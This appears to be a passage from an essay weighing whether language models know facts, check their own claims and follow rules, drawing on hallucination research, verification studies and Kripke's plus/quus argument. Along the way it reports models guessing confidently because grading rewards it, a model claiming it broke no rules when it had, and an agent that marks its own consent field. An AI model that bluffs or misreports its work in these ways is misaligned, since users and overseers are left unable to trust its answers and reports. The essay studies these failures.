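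How well a model does on the recognition test depends on the subject. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because a person's name doesn't indicate the date. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will lack the birthday it needs, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species is then roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

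The exact version of the estimate subtracts some corrections, including one for the amount of data. That correction is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with 100 million, so the estimate is informative only for large collections. It also concerns facts with no pattern behind them, so it does not limit how well a model can do at arithmetic, for example. It fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since that date appears in the data many times.

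The model's probabilities may be reasonable in such cases, and the error is in stating a date at all. If the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it is well calibrated, but if it then prints one of them, that date will almost certainly be wrong.

"Hallucination" can also mean something other than stating a falsehood. In an earlier version of this theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything in the distribution of documents that the training data come from. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't require a fact to be true. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Repeating one of Wikipedia's errors would not count as a hallucination, but stating a correct new theorem would. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real training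 text does contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their minimum.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

These errors are not inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that no model will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but that any model can abstain.

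Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate because of how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

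They propose telling the model a confidence target, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this target, which does not match its own formula.)

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under ordinary grading, answering has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so it should answer. With the 0.75 target, the expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain and score 0. The expected scores for other cases are as follows.

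| Confidence in the answer | Ordinary grading | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.75 (penalty 3) | Target 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. Testers can run the same questions with several targets and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call success on this test "behavioural calibration". This is a good test of the part of the knowledge criterion about admitting ignorance, because the model only has to decide correctly whether to answer and doesn't have to report a percentage.

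The argument shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but it does not measure how much training against such tests changes a model. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that emphasises public benchmarks is convenient for a developer. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training however the leaderboards score them, but it would then risk a lower ranking, which is the commercial pressure the paper describes.

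### How often recent models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. The website Live in the Future reports its results for three models from the first half of 2026. The test's hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it leaves out correct answers. The last two columns below convert this rate into shares of all questions, ignoring partly correct answers.

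| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 57% | 50% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 57% | 36% | 15.5% | 27.5% |

The accuracy figures for Gemini and Claude may be unreliable. Live in the Future gives them as approximate, and both match the models' scores on a different index in the same table, so someone may have copied them by mistake. The hallucination rates do not have this problem. When GPT-5.5 could not give the right answer, it abstained about one time in seven, while Claude Opus 4.7 abstained nearly two times in three.

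If the accuracy figures are right, the three models score the same under ordinary grading. Deducting one point per wrong answer gives GPT-5.5 a score of 20 out of 100, Gemini 35.5 and Claude 41.5. Deducting three points gives them −54, −7.5 and 10.5. The three-point scores are hypothetical, and a model that knew about the larger penalty might have abstained more often.

These figures support the claim that models do not guess only because they lack knowledge, since differences in what they had learned cannot easily explain such different rates. However, the figures are second-hand, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so they do not establish how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 guesses. They also include no human participants. An ordinary adult would probably get far fewer specialist questions right, but it would be more useful to compare how often that person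 gave a confident wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance.

A high abstention rate does not prove good calibration. A model could abstain often by declining questions at random, regardless of how likely it was to answer them correctly. Testers can detect this by making the model answer the questions it declined. If it does much worse on them than on the rest, it was declining the right ones. Even then, a model that declines questions when it is 70% sure withholds a right answer seven times in ten. A researcher identified in The Independent as Dr Coll says that training models to be more cautious might reduce hallucinations but could also affect their usefulness.

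Older evidence suggests that models have information about their own uncertainty and do not always use it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the model gave to its answers matched how often they were right before the final training by reinforcement, but matched less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer is correct. This counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that no internal signal of doubt lies behind a model's "I'm not sure". A signal that researchers can read may still have little effect on the answer, but in that case the model has the signal and fails to use it.

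### What search changes

Many models now search the web before answering, so they may find a fact, such as a birthday, that appeared only once or never in their training data. Kalai and colleagues report that several studies found fewer hallucinations with search. Ethan Mollick informally checked Claude Fable 5.2's literature course and found no major errors, which is consistent with those studies.

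Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If it turns up nothing definite and answers are graded only as right or wrong, making one up has a higher expected score than not answering. Search may also not help with mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although the prompt contained everything it needed. The model received the word in chunks like "EEP" and "SEE" instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

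For the theories of knowledge, search matters most because it can give a model grounds for what it states. A model that finds a regulation, quotes the relevant line and answers from it has done roughly what the good clerk does. Floridi and colleagues say that models do not check their claims against reality unless other systems assist them, and that this need for assistance proves their point. It does support their point about the network alone, but a person who looks up a date in a library also depends on other systems, and we usually say afterwards that the person knows the date.

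Search also weakens Hila's objection that people control the sample from which a model learns, because a model can now consult material that appeared after its training. People wrote most of that material too, but the same is true of what a historian reads. The remaining objection is that the model must be able to judge evidence. Like the clerk, a model that trusts a misprinted handbook will be wrong, or right only by luck.

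### Facts and what people believe about them

Understanding what knowledge is also involves distinguishing facts from beliefs, which can be false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues began testing whether models can do this in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), tests 24 models on 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true. Others state that the user or a third person believes something, and test whether the model acknowledges the belief.

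In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou describes a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes people use. The correct answer is 10%, because the question is about his belief, but ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth.

Nature Asia's press release (2025), which has the same title as the paper, gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models.

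| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction when "I believe that…" introduces a false belief instead of a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction when "Mary believes that…" does | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o acknowledged true first-person beliefs 98.2% of the time and false ones 64.4% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the rates were over 90% and 14.4%. Zou was surprised that models designed for reasoning still had trouble acknowledging false first-person beliefs.

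The results with "Mary" cast doubt on the title's suggestion that models cannot tell belief from fact, at least for the newer ones. These models could report someone else's false belief almost as well as a true one, so they had some way of representing a belief that they would reject. A likelier explanation is that developers train models to correct users' mistakes, and the models do this even when asked about the user's own belief. That looks more like a badly applied rule than a missing concept, but it would still be a failure, because a doctor who needs to record what a patient believes cannot work with an assistant that only corrects the patient.

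The experiment tests how models treat other people's beliefs more than whether they know what they state themselves. The verification scores are more direct evidence of whether they know it, and by 2025 the newer models were right about 91% of the time. These models are now old too, so neither that score nor the failure with first-person beliefs describes the models of late 2026.

### Which kinds of knowledge the evidence supports

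If reliabilism is right, current models know a great deal. Their answers about well-documented facts come from a process that is usually right, and it doesn't matter that they can't explain how it works. They don't know rare facts that they merely guess correctly. The same evidence supports Hila's concession that models have something like animal knowledge, if a stable tendency to give and use an answer is enough for belief.

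Whether models have justified true belief depends on what counts as grounds. If learning from mostly accurate sources is enough, the verdict is the same as the reliabilist's. If a believer must also have reasons, a model that searches can supply some, but a quotation beside the answer does not show that the answer depended on it. A tester could change "six months" to "twelve months" in the quoted document and ask again. If the model still says six, without mentioning the conflict, the document was not its reason. A model that passes many such tests is using its sources as grounds, although a Gettier case can still arise when a source is right by accident.

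The evidence for reflective knowledge is mixed. A model that abstains on nearly two thirds of the questions it doesn't answer correctly probably has some sensitivity to the limits of its knowledge, and one that abstains on a seventh has much less or makes less use of it. Neither figure shows that a model can inspect the basis of its answers, which is what Hila requires. Research on internal activations is more relevant because it looks directly for a signal that an answer is wrong, but predicting that an answer is wrong requires much less than understanding why another is right.

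*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a paper on regulation, argues that trustworthy output must be accurate and rest on justified reasoning, because users examine a source less critically as it appears more authoritative. Someone who finds an error in one of every thousand answers, rather than one in ten, will probably stop checking and then miss the next error. This is part of the worry behind the term "epistemia". The paper makes a good argument about when to trust a model, but like Lenat and Marcus's list, it doesn't establish a condition for general intelligence.

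Most of what people know would also fail a strict reflective test. A critic who says that current models know nothing therefore has to either deny that the models have any beliefs or accept a standard under which people know much less than they think.

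## Can current models check their own claims?

A model that can partly predict its own errors still needs a way to check its answers. It can reread an answer, a second model can judge it, or a test outside both models can check it. Such tests include running a program, consulting a source and using a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks mechanically whether each step of a formal proof is valid. People call all of these methods "verification", but they offer very different levels of assurance.

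### When checking is easier than answering

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Once someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that they are correct. Many programming tasks are also easier to check than to do. You can see whether a program has put a list of names in alphabetical order without knowing how to write the program. A model that usually fails at such a task can still be useful, because it can keep producing answers until one passes the check.

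Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both require knowledge the model lacks. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't find the right date by rereading its guess. Checking can even be harder than answering. A model can claim in a second that a 300-page contract has no loopholes, but confirming this takes perhaps a week.

An imperfect checker can still help a lot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. A checker accepts 27 of the 30 right answers (90%) and 14 of the 70 wrong ones (20%). About 66% of the 41 accepted answers are right.

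This improvement depends on the checker catching the model's mistakes. If both learned the same misconception, the checker will be as likely to accept the wrong answer as a right one. The table shows what happens if the checker accepts 90% of such shared errors and 20% of other errors.

| Wrong answers that are shared errors | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
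|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Half | 27 | 38.5 | 41% |
| All | 27 | 63 | 30% |

In the last row, the checker adds no information. A second checker with the same acceptance rates, but with mistakes unrelated to the first one's, would raise the 66% to about 90%. If every error is shared, the figure stays at 30% no matter how many checkers are added.

### Rereading an answer

A model that rereads its own answer may repeat its errors, because the same network produces the answer and the review. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how well rereading worked in the models of the time. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer, then asked the question again with the review included, for up to two rounds. In a second version, they used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

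| Model and type of question | First answer | After two rounds of review | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them had used an answer key to decide when the model should try again. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so a model that gets to choose again after a wrong answer will score higher even if it guesses. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

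Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also suspected that asking a model to review its answer pushes it towards a different one, whether or not the first was right. The wording of the request made some difference, but none of the three versions they tried on GPT-4 Turbo helped. With the best one, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds of review.

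"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tested having models judge each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated school mathematics problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem, and scored 83.0%. A majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Copies of one model probably share many errors, so it isn't surprising that debate did no better than voting.

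Developers have since trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which makes the models more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. If rechecking a calculation sometimes corrects a wrong answer, the model will recheck more often, without being programmed to. ARC Prize (2025) published extracts from such reasoning. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its proposed solution fails a requirement of the puzzle and looks for another arrangement.

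Longer reasoning doesn't always include more checking. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A researcher could test whether a model's rereading of its reasoning affects the result by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and seeing whether the final answer is still correct.

Recent research still finds limits in models' ability to correct themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. Without outside help, the two weaker models it tested corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model from DeepSeek. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. The rates are not directly comparable, though, because a stronger model's errors are probably concentrated on the hardest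 questions, while a weaker model's include many slips that are easy to fix.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, summarises the research as showing that self-correction remains limited without external feedback. It adds that a model's explanation of its own error may not match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A convincing explanation of an error is therefore not good evidence that the model has found the cause.

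### What a verdict rests on

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts checks into six "verification autonomy levels" by where the standard comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own declaration | Nothing | "I checked it" |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem or the code | The answer matches the rule | The answer has the requested format |
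| L2 | Independent ground truth | The proposed answers are correct | Substituting a solution into an equation |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | No answer is missing either | Solving the equation and comparing all the solutions |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, for every case in the domain | The Rust compiler's memory-safety check |
| L5 | A universal checker | Any property at all | Impossible |

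People most easily overlook the step from L2 to L3. Suppose a model says the solution of x² = 2x is 2. Substitution gives 4 = 4, so the answer passes. But 0 is also a solution, and substituting 2 can't show that 0 is missing. One of Yin's test problems had the same two answers. The system proposed only 2, and the substitution check passed it. A program that solved the problem independently and compared the full sets of solutions would have caught the omission.

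Yin also places a second language model's verdict at L0, because models tend to make similar mistakes. This rating is reasonable as a statement about guarantees, but the verdict can still be informative when the models share only some errors, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Yin accepts that the levels don't measure accuracy. For example, Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia tool that uses a language model to check a chatbot's incoming and outgoing messages. Both checks are L0, but in the trial the incoming check stopped every attack and the outgoing check stopped none.

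No checker reaches L5, because some questions have no general method of solution. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) uses this result to argue that language models are "incapable in principle of delivering guarantees". But the same limit applies to Lean, which does guarantee particular proofs. Nobody has shown that people can escape the limit either, so a criterion for human-level intelligence can't reasonably demand L5.

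Better checks did not improve accuracy in Yin's main experiment. A language model split each of 20 mathematics problems into parts, and a conventional program checked the parts. The combined system solved 16, 15 and 13 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. The checking program had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model often gave it the wrong parts to check. Yin acknowledges that the problems were too easy for the combined system to improve on the model alone.

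The evidence for the scale is limited. Yin's case studies used a single family of models and mostly tests that Yin designed. When copies of a language model applied the levels to about 50 checking schemes, they agreed fairly well with each other but only moderately with Yin. No independent human raters have applied the scale.

### Recognising what can be checked

Before checking a claim, a system has to work out what kind of check would settle it. A parking clerk can confirm from dates that a permit applicant has lived in the town for six months. If the regulation also required a "genuine need" for a permit, the clerk would have to judge whether the applicant had one.

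In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can distinguish requirements that a fixed procedure can settle from those that need judgement. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) classified each of 832 requirements from six collections, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent.

The four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, such as simple formatting instructions. On the regulations, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model was consistently cautious about labelling requirements as mechanically checkable. GPT-4o wrongly gave that label to only 1% of the requirements that call for judgement in the regulations, the lowest rate of the four, but to 71% of those in the credit agent's rules, the highest.

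The mistake matters for one of the agent's rules, which forbids it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can't check whether the agent obeyed this rule by reading the field, because the agent fills it in. The program would only confirm that the agent had recorded consent, which is the same problem as with a clerk's "checked" stamp.

Agreement among the four models was a useful filter when they made different mistakes. When all four said a requirement from the regulations was mechanically checkable, they were right 97% of the time. On the agent's rules, where they erred in the same direction, this fell to 83% (34 of 41), compared with 67% for labelling every rule as checkable.

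Rhodes then tested the checks instead of trusting the labels. A model wrote a check for each rule, and the procedure kept the check only if it read fields the agent couldn't alter, responded to changes in those fields and gave the same result when the records were reworded. It kept checks for 20 rules, of which 17 (85%) were mechanically checkable. That was barely better than relying on agreement among the models, which covered twice as many rules. Rhodes reports that the procedure missed its target.

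The most striking result rests on a small sample. The credit agent had 73 rules, of which 24 were classified as needing judgement, so GPT-4o's 71% represents 17 rules. Rhodes gives an uncertainty range roughly 35 percentage points wide. Twenty of the 24 rules had both a mechanical part and a judgement part, and could have been classified as mechanical instead. The labels treated as correct for the regulations also came from a language model. In a follow-up with 53 FINRA rules labelled by one person, the models disagreed about as much as before, but all four leaned towards caution.

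The models tested are also old. Rhodes later added one trained to reason at length, which did worse than the others on the agent's rules. But that model was small, so its result is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The study better supports the claim that this ability needs separate testing than the claim that current models lack it.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that models can produce claims and have them checked. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, whether a person or a model wrote it and however confident the author was. Lean flags any proof that contains the word "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step.

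The guarantee covers the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem someone had in mind. On Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so Lean accepts a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can also be proved, whatever it concludes. A person who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and definitions, though not necessarily the thousands of lines of proof. Yin makes the same point about a system in which Lean checks each step but a language model writes the statements.

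In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge and published its attempts. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The problems required long arguments in specialised fields, so checking a proof could take an expert a long time.

Six months later, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, this time with Lean proofs. An internal version of Astra produced the solutions. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and answers to three Erdős problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. According to the announcement,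 quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

A model that can do this translation does much of the checking itself. It has to turn an argument written for mathematicians into one with no gaps, and Lean rejects the result if any gaps remain. People were still involved in the August release, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

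Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that when Astra came out in September, OpenAI said it had resolved or made "substantial progress" on old problems. Mathematicians have to judge whether such progress is substantial.

Willison (2026) noticed that in the August release, OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without reaching a solution. That number matters for the verification criterion, although failed attempts don't make the ten proofs any less valid. If Astra had also declared 200 other problems solved and Lean had rejected those proofs, Astra and Lean together would still be excellent, but the model's own judgement of its proofs would be poor.

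### Where no mechanical check exists

No program can take a patient's notes and certify that a diagnosis is correct, as Lean can certify a mathematical proof, although a laboratory test can be decisive for some diseases. Experts also often disagree. Rhodes cites field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which agreement between clinicians was only 0.20 to 0.39 for six diagnoses and lower for three others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

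Yin tried a partial check on 20 fictional cases. The model got all ten textbook cases right and, according to a human reviewer, eight of the ten harder ones. In the other two, it reached a confident conclusion from too little evidence, once without any laboratory results. A simple rule for detecting missing information flagged both, along with a third case that the reviewer had marked as correct.

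Yin then replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. If some findings are missing, the program calculates the lowest and highest scores that are still possible. One patient's score could have been anywhere from 3 to 8, so the program did not support a firm diagnosis. Another patient's score could only have been from 7 to 9, which indicates high risk whatever the missing result was.

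This check can show that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but it can't show that the patient has appendicitis. The trial used only a few fictional cases, and Yin decided the disputed one, so it illustrates an approach without showing how well it would work in a hospital. Taste is similarly hard to check. Claude Fable 5.2 quickly fixed its joyless literature course after Ethan Mollick complained, but no program could have detected that the course was joyless.

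### ARC Prize's two conditions

In December 2025, ARC Prize proposed an explanation for this unevenness. AI could already automate a task reliably, with no new science, if the underlying model had enough knowledge of the field and the task provided a verifiable feedback signal. ARC Prize cited gold-medal performance at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result in a major programming contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two conditions but describes the first as coverage in the pretraining text.

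Part of their evidence came from "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. ARC's earlier puzzles suit this method because each includes a few solved examples, which a proposed rule has to reproduce before the system applies it to a new grid. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also identifies refinement as the common theme of the best entries, but contrasts the amount of computing it needs with the low effort of human thinking.

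ARC Prize also found signs that familiarity with ARC was helping. It gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, though ARC Prize couldn't tell whether this was intentional.

Results from 2026 fit the condition about feedback fairly well. Models made striking progress in mathematics, where Lean provides feedback. In METR's November tests, they did poorly at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, which need human judgement. However, this difference may partly reflect where developers chose to spend money. Chollet and colleagues themselves say that progress depends on how much society is willing to pay for knowledge and for building verifiers.

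"Reliably" was too strong, because Astra still falls well short of full marks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, which both cover familiar kinds of computer work. A defender of the two conditions could answer that even when a computer can score the finished work, the model may not get feedback while doing it. For example, an agent that sends an invoice to the wrong customer might see only a message that the invoice was sent.

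The evidence supports the condition about knowledge less well. Specialised knowledge hardly helps in ARC-AGI-3, yet Astra was near-perfect on it with OpenAI's memory features. Astra did have plenty of feedback, because the games show the result of every move. A model may therefore need less prior knowledge than ARC Prize supposed if it can easily experiment and see the results.

### Whether checks with tools count

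The model can count as checking its own claims in these cases even though it relies on Lean, because people rely on tools too. An accountant who adds up a column with a spreadsheet has checked the total, even if the accountant couldn't have done the sum mentally. If the verification criterion excluded tools, it would exclude much of the checking that professionals do.

An accountant who uses a spreadsheet still has to enter the right figures and correct the report if the totals differ. A model should meet the same standard. Running a program counts as checking the model's claim only if the program could have shown the claim to be wrong. If the test fails and the model still reports success, the system hasn't met the criterion, however good the tool is.

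By this standard, the best current models with the right tools meet the verification criterion for formal proofs and for much of programming. They meet it on both the behavioural and the process readings, because they make a real comparison that can reveal a mismatch. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but this is not a serious objection, since a human programmer also has to ask the client whether a specification is right.

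The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about the many claims that no program can test. People also have trouble checking these claims, as the DSM-5 trials show, so a fair test would compare models with people. It would give doctors and models the same incomplete case notes and count how often each asks for the missing result before giving a diagnosis.

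## Do current models follow rules consistently?

Someone who checks every result carefully can still be applying the wrong rule. The clerk who relied on library cards made only correct decisions until the library changed its policy, and those decisions would not have revealed the problem. Philosophers have asked whether a person's past behaviour can ever settle which rule they were following, and their answers affect what a test of a model can show.

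### Plus and quus

The best-known version of the problem is in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, since nobody has done infinitely many sums.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then claims that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

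- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5. All your earlier sums involved smaller numbers, so they fit quus and plus equally well. The sceptic grants that you remember those sums perfectly, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

Remembering an instruction doesn't answer the sceptic. Perhaps you learned to add by putting two piles of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic can reply that by "counting" you meant a procedure that gives the usual number for small piles and 5 for large ones. Any explanation of "counting" will use more words that the sceptic can reinterpret.

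Kripke thought it would be intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything by their words. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor the solution he described.

One common reply is that you mean plus because you are disposed to give the sum when someone asks for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this:

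- **Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits your dispositions equally well.
- **Error.** Smith regularly forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If Smith's dispositions determined what he meant by "plus", 28 would be the correct answer to the question as he understands it.
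- **Normativity.** A disposition determines what you will answer, but a rule determines what you should answer.

Simon Blackburn answered the finitude problem by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without first changing, whereas a person would need a different brain, perhaps one the size of the universe, to add the longest numbers.

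Jared Warren has tried to solve the error problem by counting only the responses that people give in normal conditions and repeat when they recheck. Smith's 28 would not count if he corrected it on a second look. But *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024) reports that critics doubt anyone can say which conditions are normal without already assuming what the person means.

David Lewis instead relied on some properties being more natural than others. Being a table is more natural than being a "tabair", which Kripke defined as a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. Lewis held that we should interpret people as thinking about the most natural properties that fit the evidence, which would presumably favour plus over quus. Reiland accepts the objection that people can't consult facts about naturalness when deciding how to use a word, but thinks the view may still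 explain the content of thoughts.

In the solution Kripke describes, we stop looking for a fact about the individual that determines what he means. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes look like ordinary slips. This is useful because we can then tell which grocers will give us five apples when we ask for five.

### What the argument implies for models

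*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this emphasis on a community to argue that language models don't follow rules. It accepts that a machine can produce sequences that match addition, but holds that following the rule requires a place in a shared practice, where other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) similarly contrast a speaker, who has to answer to a continuing practice, with a model taking a test, which is scored only against a benchmark that records past judgements about fixed cases.

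The contrast is less sharp once people use the model, because programmers reject its code, customers complain, and developers use some of those complaints in later training. The model's place in the practice is still weaker than a person's, since a correction during use normally leaves the network unchanged. But it is hard to see why that would prevent a model from following the rule of addition today if its answers and mistakes were like a competent accountant's.

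The sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to models, so it can't show that people follow rules and models don't. It also doesn't predict how a model will behave. Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse in models' accuracy on longer numbers. But people have also done only finitely many sums, and most who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add six-digit ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model can do the same.

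The argument does show that those experiments need cases on which the intended rule and its likely rivals give different answers, because success on a set of cases supports every rule that gives the same answers on those cases. For example, an inspector who suspects that the parking clerk uses library cards should send in a new resident who already has one.

### Four different abilities

People use "following a rule" to mean at least four abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having another. For example, native English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives.

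| Ability | What the parking clerk does | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a rule | Tells an applicant that the period is six months | Ask for the rule |
| Inferring a rule | Works out the period from a file of old decisions | Show cases without the rule |
| Applying a rule over many steps | Treats the thousandth form like the first | Supply the rule and make the task longer |
| Obeying a rule against another goal | Refuses a friend who has lived there for five months | Give the system a reason to break the rule |

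Fair Observer's *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025) describes a November 2024 experiment that found a gap between stating a rule and applying it. In a well-known puzzle, a man has to take a tiger, a goat and some hay across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If he isn't there, the tiger will eat the goat and the goat will eat the hay. ChatGPT-4o could recite these rules and usually solved the puzzle.

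The researchers then added a bucket of meat, which the tiger would also eat, and a rule that hay and meat in the same place protected each other. The man can now take the goat, the meat, the hay and the tiger across in that order, without bringing anything back. ChatGPT-4o succeeded in 2 of 13 attempts. In 12 of the 13 it used the same nine steps, evidently adapted from the original puzzle, and it sometimes left the goat alone with the hay but wrote that it had broken no rules. The researchers had an interest in the result because they were also working with a patented logic engine intended to help with such problems. The model is also now old.

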